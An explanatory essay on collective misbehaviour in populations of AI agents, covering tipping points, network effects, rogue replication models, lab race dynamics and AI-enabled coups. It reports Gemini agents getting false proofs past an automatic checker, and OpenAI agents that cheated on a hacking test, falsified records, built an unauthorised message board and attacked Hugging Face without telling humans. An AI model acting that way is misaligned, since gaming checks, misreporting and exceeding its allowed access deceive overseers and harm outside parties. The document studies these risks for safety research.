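Researchers planted the first cheat in most of those experiments, but in a case study by Google DeepMind it arose by itself. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how 100 Gemini agents worked together on 71 unproved mathematical statements. They could send messages, post on a public board and study a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed an automatic check.

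The agents solved 37 of the problems honestly in the first hour. One agent then found a flaw that let it get false proofs past the checker. Its false proofs went into the library, where other agents found them and worked out the method. Within half an hour, the group had gotten false proofs accepted for all 34 remaining problems.

Nine of the 100 agents cheated without hesitation. Another five refused at first but later joined in, one after concluding that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Twenty-four tried to expose or resist the cheating, for example by checking the library, warning others or filing complaints. The other 62 never noticed the cheating.

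Of the 100 agents, 86 never cheated, so the group was far from tipping by head count. But a few fast cheaters could still take every remaining problem, because the system permanently gave each one to the first agent whose proof passed. The whistleblowers outnumbered the cheaters but could not reverse a result, and nobody read their complaints until the run was over.

One of Vaid's experiments suggests that such a power would help. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line stating that an audit had overturned an accepted cheat and that the cheater had been penalized. Cutting off communication might have slowed the cheating among the DeepMind agents, but it would also have kept the whistleblowers from finding it.

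### What moves the tipping point

The share of misbehaving agents needed to turn a group varies. One in 48 was enough to turn a group choosing between two letters, while six in 12 had almost no effect on agents with a clear rule to follow. In the second test, Magistrali and Shani told the agents never to dismiss an alert if a required record was missing. The honest agents dismissed such alerts 1.1% of the time, both with no attackers and when half the group were attackers who silently dismissed them every time. When the attackers also gave an argument, the figure rose to 4.9%.

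A clear rule isn't always enough, since Vaid's agents also had one and most of them broke it. The difference may be that an honest programmer had to accept a failed test, whereas an honest security agent could still finish its task. If so, a minority has more influence when it offers a way to succeed that the rules forbid.

The tipping point also depends on the committed agents' position in the network. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated the naming game in networks of 10,000 agents, using choices recorded from four language models. In the most uneven network, a few agents had dozens of connections and about half had only four or five. The median tipping point was 3% when the committed agents had the most connections, 16% when they were in random positions and 35% when they had the fewest.

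These three figures are nearly the same if we count places in conversations instead of agents. The best-connected agents had about six times the average number of connections, so 3% of the population filled roughly 19% of the places. The least connected had about half the average, so 35% of the population filled roughly 18%. Agents in random positions filled about 16%. Counting agents can therefore be as misleading about influence as it is about capability. One agent that writes to a library everyone reads may have more influence than a hundred that talk only to their neighbours.

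Group size can also change the outcome. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that chance often decides which word a small group adopts, while a large enough group that reaches agreement always adopts the same one. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. With one pair of words, individual Llama agents preferred one, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other, so a test with five agents would have given the wrong impression of how 5,000 would behave.

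The answer also depends on what counts as turning a group. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that making 10% of agents stubborn hardly changed a group's average opinion but often kept the group from reaching consensus. The rate of consensus fell from 91% to 17% for one small model, and from 100% to zero for a Llama model. The paper concludes that the shape of a network poorly predicts what its agents will do. This conflicts with Passaro and colleagues' advice to map who talks to whom, but they measured whether a whole group adopted a new word, while this paper measured average opinion.

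Preventing agreement can be harmless or dangerous, depending on the task. A stubborn 10% of agents may be enough to stop an attack that requires agreement, but the same 10% could keep a failing system running if the agents must agree before they shut it down.

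## When does a group of unsafe agents grow by itself?

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, and only a few took part at first. OpenAI later let three outside researchers from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research study the agents' messages and records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the attack grew.

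On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents to take ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw, and OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. Perhaps 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone in. Agents given these tasks began to look for ways to cheat.

Late on 8 July, one of them asked for help where other agents could see the message. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this unauthorised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

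The attack on Hugging Face began as one of several projects on the board. On 11 July an agent found a way into the company's systems, and the share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20% to more than 90% within the day. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, and the researchers couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### Was the unsafe share 2% or 90%?

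The share of agents that attacked depends on which agents we count. OpenAI hasn't published exactly how many agents it launched, so we assume 30,000 in the first row of the table.

| Agents counted | Share that attacked |
|---|---|
| All agents launched, if there were 30,000 | about 2% |
| The roughly 1,200 that used the board | about 58% |
| The 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began | over 90% |

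The 2% is an estimate of how likely a newly launched agent was to end up attacking, while the 90% describes what an agent usually did after some time among the others.

The agents that never used the board may have been no safer than those that did. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many of the other agents probably had a task they could solve, so they had less reason to cheat. If OpenAI had given every agent an impossible task, the share might have been much higher than 2%.

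About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The 700 agents therefore count as two failures if we count by trained model.

### Why the agents joined

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing their tasks. But they expected a scorer to read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, and they hoped to learn more about this scorer from Hugging Face's systems.

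Wijk and colleagues had an AI model sort the reasons of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Most agents had several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Login details or computers that the group could share | 66 |
| A chance of finding something useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
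| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers didn't have time to check this sorting closely. If it is roughly right, most agents joined to further their own tasks rather than because another agent told them to. They gained nothing by joining, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had found its answer.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent reasoned that its task was impossible and its peers were already attacking, so it should continue. The researchers describe only one agent that refused altogether. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. By contrast, 24 of the 100 DeepMind agents in the mathematics case tried to expose or resist the cheating.

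These findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates the researchers could cover, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove confidential details. The researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. It made errors that they missed for some time. Copies of it had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it misled them. The records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had falsified.

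It is unclear whether this was a case of safe members forming an unsafe group. Agents were already trying to cheat before they found the board, so they weren't well behaved alone. But Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some goals that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, partly because some members risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

### Growth without cooperation

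OpenAI had started every agent in the attack, so the group could grow only by recruiting agents that were already running. When those agents stopped, the attack faded. A group that could also start new agents, for example with stolen accounts or on hacked computers, might have kept going. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka published a mathematical model of when such a group would grow, covering both recruits and new agents.

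Suppose that 100 unsafe agents each try once a week to add members to their group. Each attempt has a chance q of succeeding, and a success adds κ (kappa) members on average. The group also loses a fraction μ (mu) of its members each week, because agents run out of money, lose access or get caught. For a group of N agents:

average change in a week = N × (κ × q − μ)

If κ is 2, μ is 0.4 and q is 10%, the 100 agents add 20 members and lose 40, which leaves 80. If q is 30%, they add 60 and lose 40, which leaves 120. The group stays the same size when q equals μ ÷ κ, which is 20% here.

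Starting with more agents doesn't make the group grow. A group of 1,000 agents that succeed 10% of the time shrinks to 800 in a week, and a smaller group would shrink by the same proportion. Similarly, a disease dies out if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, however many people have it at the start. So when agents don't cooperate, a safety test only has to measure how capable each agent is.

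### How cooperation creates a threshold

Cooperation changes the result because a large group may succeed where a small one fails. Suppose all N agents work together on one attempt each week, and its chance of success, p(N), rises with N. A success lets each existing member add κ new ones. The group's size then changes by an average of N × (κ × p(N) − μ) per week. The break-even success rate, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit, is still μ ÷ κ, but a group can now reach it by growing.

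To work out how p(N) rises, they treat an attempt as a search through branching choices, like finding a way through a maze:

1. Searching a little deeper solves a fixed fraction of the cases that have failed so far.
2. Each extra level of depth multiplies the number of paths, so the work grows exponentially.
3. Twice as many agents can do twice as much work, because they explore different paths and share what they find.

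Each doubling of the group therefore buys the same extra depth, which cuts the remaining chance of failure by the same proportion:

1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref) × (N ÷ N_ref)^(−β)

Here N_ref is the size of a group that someone has tested, and p_ref is how often it succeeded. The number β (beta) measures how much cooperation helps. It is larger if extra depth solves more cases, and smaller if the paths branch more. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical population size:

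N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref) ÷ (1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

A group below this size tends to shrink and one above it tends to grow, even though the agents in both are identical. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

### From 463 agents to 86

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents together and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. The break-even rate is 20% and β is 0.035, so each doubling of the group cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4%. With 32 agents, success rises only to 12.2%. The laboratory might conclude that the size of the group hardly matters. But the formula gives:

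N_crit = 16 × (0.90 ÷ 0.80)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

A company that deployed 1,000 of these agents would be well above the threshold, even though the group shrank in its test. The table changes one value at a time.

| Change to the example | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| No change | 463 |
| Cooperation helps twice as much (β = 0.07) | 86 |
| Cooperation helps half as much (β = 0.0175) | 13,400 |
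| The 16 agents succeed 12% of the time | 244 |
| The break-even rate rises to 25% | 2,900 |

The threshold is this sensitive because the exponent contains 1/β, which is large when β is small. Better models can lower the threshold quickly, since raising the success rate by two percentage points nearly halves it. If defenders remove 50% of the agents each week instead of 40%, the break-even rate rises from 20% to 25% and the threshold becomes six times as high.

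If the model is right, defenders wouldn't have to catch every agent. A group of 1,000 that lost 60% of its members at once would fall to 400, below the threshold of 463, and would then tend to shrink on its own.

### Average groups and typical groups

Crawley and Tanaka's threshold describes the average size of a group, but a typical group can do much worse than the average. When agents cooperate, the whole week's growth depends on one attempt. Suppose again that κ is 2 and μ is 0.4, and that a group succeeds a quarter of the time. It shrinks by 40% after a failure and grows by 160% after a success, so its average growth is 10% a week. But a group that fails three times and succeeds once over four weeks ends up at 56% of its original size (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 2.6). The average rises only because a few lucky groups become very large.

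A typical group would have to succeed about 35% of the time to grow in the long run. With the other values from the example, that would raise the threshold from 463 members to about 160,000. The gap is much smaller if each attempt changes the group's size only slightly. If the group loses 2% of its members each week and a success adds 10%, a typical group needs about 600 members to grow. The danger from a given number of agents therefore depends on both how much they risk on each attempt and the ratio of losses to gains.

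### Would a larger group lose members faster?

The model also assumes that groups of every size lose the same fraction of their members. In practice, a large group may attract more attention. OpenAI's agents were already leaving one another messages in June. The group's size led to its exposure when the agents' heavy use of a shared internal system caused an outage on 4 July, prompting a security investigation. OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the system, which erased the messages, but the next agents it launched had a new message board within about a day.

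Losses can also come at once, as they did on 12 July. All eleven agents that the researchers' AI model ranked as the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early that day. A group that depends on a few coordinators may collapse after losing them, even if hundreds of other members remain, but the formula gives every member equal weight.

Cooperation can increase losses. Some of OpenAI's agents crashed their own runs while testing ideas for the group. Others recruited volunteers for risky experiments, and a volunteer whose experiment didn't work would almost certainly fail its own task. Cooperation might therefore raise both the chance of success and the success rate the group needs in order to grow.

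### Would it run out of computers or recruits?

The number of members that a success adds, κ, can stay constant only while there are more accounts, computers or agents to take over. Once these run out, the group stops growing by recruitment, even if it is far above its critical size. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents on the board had joined the attack, so few were left to recruit there.

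A group that starts new agents needs chips to run them on. The strongest open-weight models need dozens of AI chips, which few hacked computers have. However, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that two models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card replicated themselves. Weaker agents could spread to many more computers, but they would probably fail more often.

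### Would cooperation keep helping?

Crawley and Tanaka also tried less favourable assumptions about how the group's useful work grows with its size, keeping the other numbers from their example.

| How useful work grows | Groups that grow |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of agents | more than 463 |
| More slowly than the number of agents | more than about 1,714 |
| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 agents | more than about 550 |
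| Peaks at 1,500 agents and then falls | between about 761 and 2,610 |

If work levels off, no group of any size grows when β is below about 0.026. If work peaks and then falls, the threshold is about 0.033, just below the 0.035 in the example. A modest bottleneck could therefore prevent groups of any size from growing.

The evidence on bottlenecks is mixed. Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?*, a Croatian news report, describes an experiment by researchers at the laboratories where Crawley and Tanaka work. Each agent saw part of a national flag, and the group had to agree on the country. Groups of 16 did best, because smaller groups had too little evidence and larger ones split into rival camps. In destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?*, Tanaka compares this to a company that hires more people without becoming more effective.

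But breaking into a computer, unlike the flag experiment, doesn't require 85% of the group to agree. If a large group split into ten camps that each tried a different attack, one success could be enough for all of them. Crawley and Tanaka similarly argue that a large group should do less work only if its extra members can't sit idle or form separate groups.

Futurist Ramez Naam makes a broader objection in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* He argues that extra agents mostly make work faster, and that their benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly and may disappear. Each additional agent already adds less than the one before in Crawley and Tanaka's formula, so the threshold would disappear only if the benefits stopped altogether. The team that rebuilt pandoc was still improving at 1,024 agents.

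OpenAI's agents ran into bottlenecks during the July attack and got around some of them. When the board became too crowded to read easily, one agent set up a personal mailbox, and others copied the idea. After some agents posted under others' names, at least 19 began to sign their messages. Other arrangements worked badly. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

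### Data from 16 agents

β is the most important number in the formula and one of the hardest to estimate. For groups working on computer security, Crawley and Tanaka found public results only for 1, 4 and 16 agents, all from SEC-Bench Pro, a test in which agents try to build a working attack on a known flaw. β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. Across that range, the threshold in the 16-agent example falls from about 1,800 to about 90.

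Each estimate rests on three points, and many other curves would fit those points but give very different answers for 1,000 agents. Building an attack is also only one step in adding a member to a group, since the agents then have to get a new system running and keep it running. The evidence that a threshold could exist is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular number. Crawley and Tanaka call their work a toy theory and don't claim that any current population is near its threshold.

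### Earlier forecasts of rogue replication

The idea that AI agents might multiply outside human control is older than the July attack. METR introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in 2023, and METR (2024) described a threat model for "rogue replication", in which agents that copy themselves emerge and cause harm.

Much of the testing since then has measured whether a single agent has the necessary skills. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites AISI's finding that measured ability at self-replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. If real attempts succeeded 60% of the time and the break-even rate were 20%, a group could grow without any cooperation. But a test environment may be much easier than a real network where defenders look for intruders.

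AISI also saw no agent try to replicate spontaneously, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* suggests that current systems may have no lasting drive to do so. The July attack is consistent with this, because those agents were trying to pass a test, not to replicate. A person could still give agents the goal of replicating, and an agent might also add members to its group to help with some other goal.

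The Rogue Replication Timeline, a version of *AI 2027*, describes a scenario in which rogue AIs appear in mid-2026 and grow exponentially to about 100,000 instances by November, then to about a million in early 2027. Of the 100,000, about 70% earn money, 20% wage cyberwar, and 3%, or 3,000 instances, pursue destructive goals. In October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka wrote that nobody had yet observed such a takeoff, so the timeline looks too fast.

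The scenario and the critical-population model also imply different warning signs. If agents can multiply individually, a small group should begin to spread soon after the first capable model appears. If they need to cooperate, small groups may keep dying out until someone runs enough agents together, and those failures would be little evidence of what a larger group could do.

### Contagion or a common cause?

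Graber argues that the agents in the July attack were mainly responding to the same discoveries, although the jump from 20% to over 90% of the board on 11 July looks like contagion, in which each attacker makes others more likely to join. Agents often did follow a majority in the committed-minority experiments.

Graber's analysis uses a mean field game, a mathematical model in which each member of a large crowd responds to the crowd as a whole and not to particular individuals. An agent that has cheated can attack Hugging Face in the hope of finding a way to make its answer look honest. This is worth doing only if the scorer checks for cheating. The agent also believes that attacking could get it shut down. In the model, no agent attacks unless its confidence that the scorer checks is above

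threshold = η ÷ (η + ψ + c)

Here η (eta) is the shutdown risk the agents perceive, ψ (psi) is how quickly one attacker could alter its own record, and c is the whole group's contribution, which grows with the number of agents on the board.

Suppose η is 3, ψ is 1 and c is 2. The threshold is then 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. If the board triples in size and c rises to 6, the threshold falls to 30%, and some agents that would have stayed out may now join. If nobody can alter the records, ψ and c are both zero and the threshold is 100%, so an agent with any doubt about the scorer doesn't attack. Graber therefore recommends keeping records that agents can't change.

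Each public discovery made the attack look more promising and lowered the threshold for attacking, so many agents crossed it at about the same time. They were reacting to the same discoveries, not copying one another. In the basic version of the model, attackers even discourage each other. The more agents attack, the sooner one of them should find a method that works for everybody, so waiting becomes more attractive.

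The evidence for this account is limited because Graber fitted the model to the same attack it explains. The basic version couldn't reproduce the roughly 30 hours during which only a minority attacked, but a later version did by giving agents different beliefs about the scorer. The model also leaves out the dozen or so agents that made the discoveries, so it can't explain when those discoveries happened. A quarter of the agents that joined in the busiest hour mentioned an assignment from another agent, which suggests some direct influence. Comparing similar agents with and without such assignments could test this, but the published records don't show which agents received them.

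If Graber is right, the rapid joining in July is poor evidence for a self-reinforcing takeoff. A mass attack would still become more likely as the number of agents grows, even if no agent cares how many others are attacking, because it becomes more likely that at least one agent will discover something that lets the others attack. If each agent independently has a one in 1,000 chance of making such a discovery, the chance that at least one does is 11% with 120 agents and 70% with 1,200.

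### Raising the numbers slowly

Crawley and Tanaka conclude that testing a small group can't show that a larger one is safe. They propose "population pacing", in which a laboratory increases the number of agents in steps inside a controlled environment. At each step, it would measure how often the group succeeds at hacking or copying itself, and estimate how many new agents a success could support and how quickly defenders would shut agents down. It would then estimate the critical population size, keep its deployments below that size, and repeat the process for every new generation of models.

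The experiments in which groups of Llama agents settled on a word that individual agents disfavoured also support testing groups at full size. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports in a summary of that work that the effects of group size can't be extrapolated.

Pacing could be expensive. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, going from 16 agents to 64 raises the success rate from 10% to 14.3%. By a standard statistical formula, a laboratory would need about 900 attempts at each size, or about 72,000 agent runs in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even then, a small error in β could move the estimated threshold by hundreds of agents. Testing at the size the laboratory intends to deploy would be more reliable, but OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents on a single problem, and testing that many on hacking tasks would cost far more.

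Such tests could also be dangerous. The July attack took place during a test of hacking skill, in an environment that OpenAI expected to keep the agents apart. If a laboratory raises the number of agents until they can break out, it needs an environment that can contain a group of that size. Simulated networks with no internet connection could make the early steps safer, although results there might differ from results against real defenders.

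Companies can also set simpler limits that don't require knowing the critical size. Reid and colleagues list caps on the number of agents, the resources they use, and total spending. These limits work best before agents escape, because once agents are running on other people's computers, no single organisation has the authority to shut them all down.

A cap also has to cover all the agents that can reach one another, which may be more than the company intended. OpenAI tested thousands of agents that were each meant to run alone, but about 1,200 of them became a single group.

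## Is it safer for few or many developers to hold the most capable AI?

OpenAI ran every agent in the July attack, so one company had the authority to shut them all down. If ten companies had run the same agents, each could have stopped only its own. The number of independent actors, such as companies and governments, can therefore matter as much as the number of agents.

In most mathematical models of AI development, having few developers is safer, because companies that race one another have reasons to neglect safety. But most of these models end when someone builds the first very capable system. They leave out what its owner does with it, which is the main worry of people who want many developers.

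### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

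Each team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much teams dislike a rival's victory. Teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 has to weigh two effects:

1. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ µ, and taking the win from a rival is worth s × e.
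2. It might have won anyway, with probability 1 ÷ n, and in that case the chance of disaster is now 0.01 higher.

The two effects balance when the safety level s = µ ÷ (e × n). If that figure is 1 or more, teams choose full safety. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. Additional teams increase the risk because a team that will probably lose has less reason to make its AI safe. Halving the enmity (e) cuts the risk from 80% to 60% with five teams, and from 50% to zero with two.

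The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams that know more, with e still at 1.

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

When skill affects who wins the race much more than skimping on safety does (µ = 10), adding teams doesn't always raise the risk. If no team's capability is known, even to itself, the risk stays at zero for up to ten teams. If each team knows only its own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two.

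If teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. When µ is 10, the average lead is 3.3 with two teams and 1.7 with five. The winner therefore has to skimp on safety to stay ahead more often when there are five teams.

### Two, three or five racing labs

Economists have recently modeled how labs choose to divide their resources. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A lab that finishes sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

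| Developers | Computing power spent on capability research | Time until AI surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Labs race harder when there are more of them, because each lab ignores the harm its speed could do to the others and because every new lab is another rival from which it can take the prize.

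The 75% figure for three labs is an assumption Gan took from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. If the figure is 25% instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4%. The model therefore gives better evidence that rivalry raises risk than of how much rivalry raises it.

The common rule gives the same 6% risk for any number of labs, so in this model the extra risk comes from rivalry, and having more labs matters only because it makes the rivalry worse. But the rule almost stops capability research for more than five years. If it can delay progress by no more than a year, the risk is 47%, not much lower than with two labs racing.

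A voluntary promise by one lab reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If one of three labs slows to the pace the rule would set, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan calculates that even if every lab spent 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk in a race would still be 54%, partly because the labs would also put more into capability research.

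### When restraint spreads

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects success to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

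The effect of limiting chips or money also depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Giving each firm more resources can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because each can then invest in both speed and safety, but it raises the risk when there are many. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a market with only two or three developers.

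The two models differ on whether one developer's caution slows its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small step only if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times what each lab keeps without winning, where N is the number of labs. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, it must be more than three times what each lab keeps, and with four, more than eight times. Below that level, rivals speed up. In Gan's model, then, one lab's caution is more likely to slow the others when there are few labs.

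Restraint may also need to start early. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced firms can agree to pause while their AI isn't too far ahead of safety research, but once the gap passes a certain point, they race. Gan adds that hidden capabilities make such pauses harder to sustain. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. But Armstrong's teams choose a safety level only once, whereas these firms can watch each other and start racing again if one breaks the pause.

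Competition can improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on one provider's AI, and finds that competing on safety leads them to invest more in it. But competition also lowers the profits that pay for safety, so adding firms can raise or lower investment.

A developer's position in the race matters as well as the number of rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people playing a race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. A large lead may therefore let the leader be careful but make the laggard reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a reckless laggard can do harm only if it wins, but a real one could cause a disaster before the leader finishes.

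### One optimist is enough

Having more actors can be dangerous even if they aren't competing and all want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider situations in which any one actor can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on its own judgement, the most optimistic actor decides for all of them. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few would do little harm, did so in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

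Suppose several developers each have a model whose release would be harmful, with a true value of −1 to the world. Each developer estimates this value with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. A single developer has a 16% chance of releasing its model. The chance that at least one developer does so is about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten. These figures assume that the errors are independent. If all the developers rely on the same faulty safety test, the chance could stay near 16% however many there are.

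Developers can reduce the problem by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, each of four actors should act only when its estimate is above 1. In the example, this threshold cuts the chance of a harmful release from 50% to 9%. A release with a true value of +1 would still happen 94% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which well-meaning actors hold back in such situations. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that they themselves concede that the historical record doesn't clearly support it.

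The same mathematics applies when any one actor can block something good. If a pause would be worth +1 but needs the consent of four developers, and each misjudges it 16% of the time, there is a 50% chance that at least one refuses. A rule that needs unanimous consent is therefore harder to agree on when there are many developers. A law avoids this problem, but only for the developers it covers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries.

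### Why many holders might prevent a coup

A single developer would not have to race rivals, but there might be nobody able to stop it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but that AI systems could replace these people. Leaders could fill an army or a ministry with AI that is loyal to them personally, someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that others trust, or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself.

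Having several independent developers could make the last two harder. Their experts could look for hidden loyalties in one another's products, and a group that attempted a coup would face opponents with comparable AI.

However, more developers also means more people who might try to seize power. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of trying, and a lone developer would always succeed. With five developers, the chance of at least one attempt is about 10%. If rivals stop 90% of attempts, the chance that one succeeds is about 1%. If they stop 50%, it is about 5%, higher than the 2% with one developer. In this example, five developers are safer than one only if rivals stop at least 80% of attempts.

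Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western countries' most advanced AI projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A single project would work more closely with the US government and would have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else.

Supporters of a single project can reply that laws could limit its power and require it to share access, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. Forethought doubts that such rules would last, since a project with enormous power could ignore them. By contrast, a company in a competitive market has to keep selling good products to survive, whatever the government's policy is.

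A single project might be better at preventing the theft of model weights. If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be 41%. One project would be safer as long as its risk stayed below 41%. But it would be a more valuable target, so it might face earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought also notes that a single project could have more staff and buildings to protect than all the separate projects combined, and that governments could require strong security from several companies.

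Merging Western projects would pool their computing power and might lengthen their lead over China, which could give them more time to pause. But it could also speed up the race between countries. China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the merged Western project's weights.

Instead of merging, developers could share what they know. In Gan's model, if every lab published its capability research immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule because none could get ahead. In practice, labs keep some findings secret, and the ones they publish also reach foreign rivals. The model leaves out deliberate misuse, including the risk that published findings would help someone build a weapon.

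### How long could a few superintelligences keep the peace?

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* makes a case for few holders even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants:

1. The first human-level AIs will probably follow their owners' orders.
2. Their owners could try to stop anyone else from building one, but this would be risky or violent, so they may not try.
3. More people will then get AI that can improve itself.
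4. Someone will eventually order an AI to hide, grow stronger and attack. The first to do so will probably win.

The post concludes that people might survive if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent AIs, but "not indefinitely". It compares this with nuclear weapons, which nine states now have without having fought a nuclear war with each other.

Suppose each holder has an independent 0.1% chance a year of launching such an attack. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one attack is 14% with three holders, 36% with nine and 99% with 100. Keeping the number small would probably delay an attack but wouldn't remove the danger, since even with three holders the chance reaches 78% over 500 years.

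The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks. Nuclear states avoid attacking one another partly because the victim could strike back. If the first AI attack wins, as the post assumes, the victim can't retaliate, and even two holders have a reason to attack first. If victims can survive and retaliate, a larger group might be stable too, because more holders could unite against an attacker. A group's stability may therefore depend less on its size than on whether its members can survive an attack and respond.

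After discussion with readers, the post's author came to expect that the first groups with such AI would try to stop others from getting it. That would leave only one or a few holders and bring back the danger of a coup. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a US project to win a monopoly would fail because China would act to prevent it. It recommends that rival states deter one another while keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

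Any plan that relies on only a few developers having the most capable AI also has to account for how quickly others catch up. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a dangerous capability held by three developers may soon be available to thousands. Such a plan might still prevent a coup or war that could succeed only with the strongest system, but it would do little to stop someone from using an older model to make a bioweapon.

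## How is a complete population model built, and which assumptions decide its answer?

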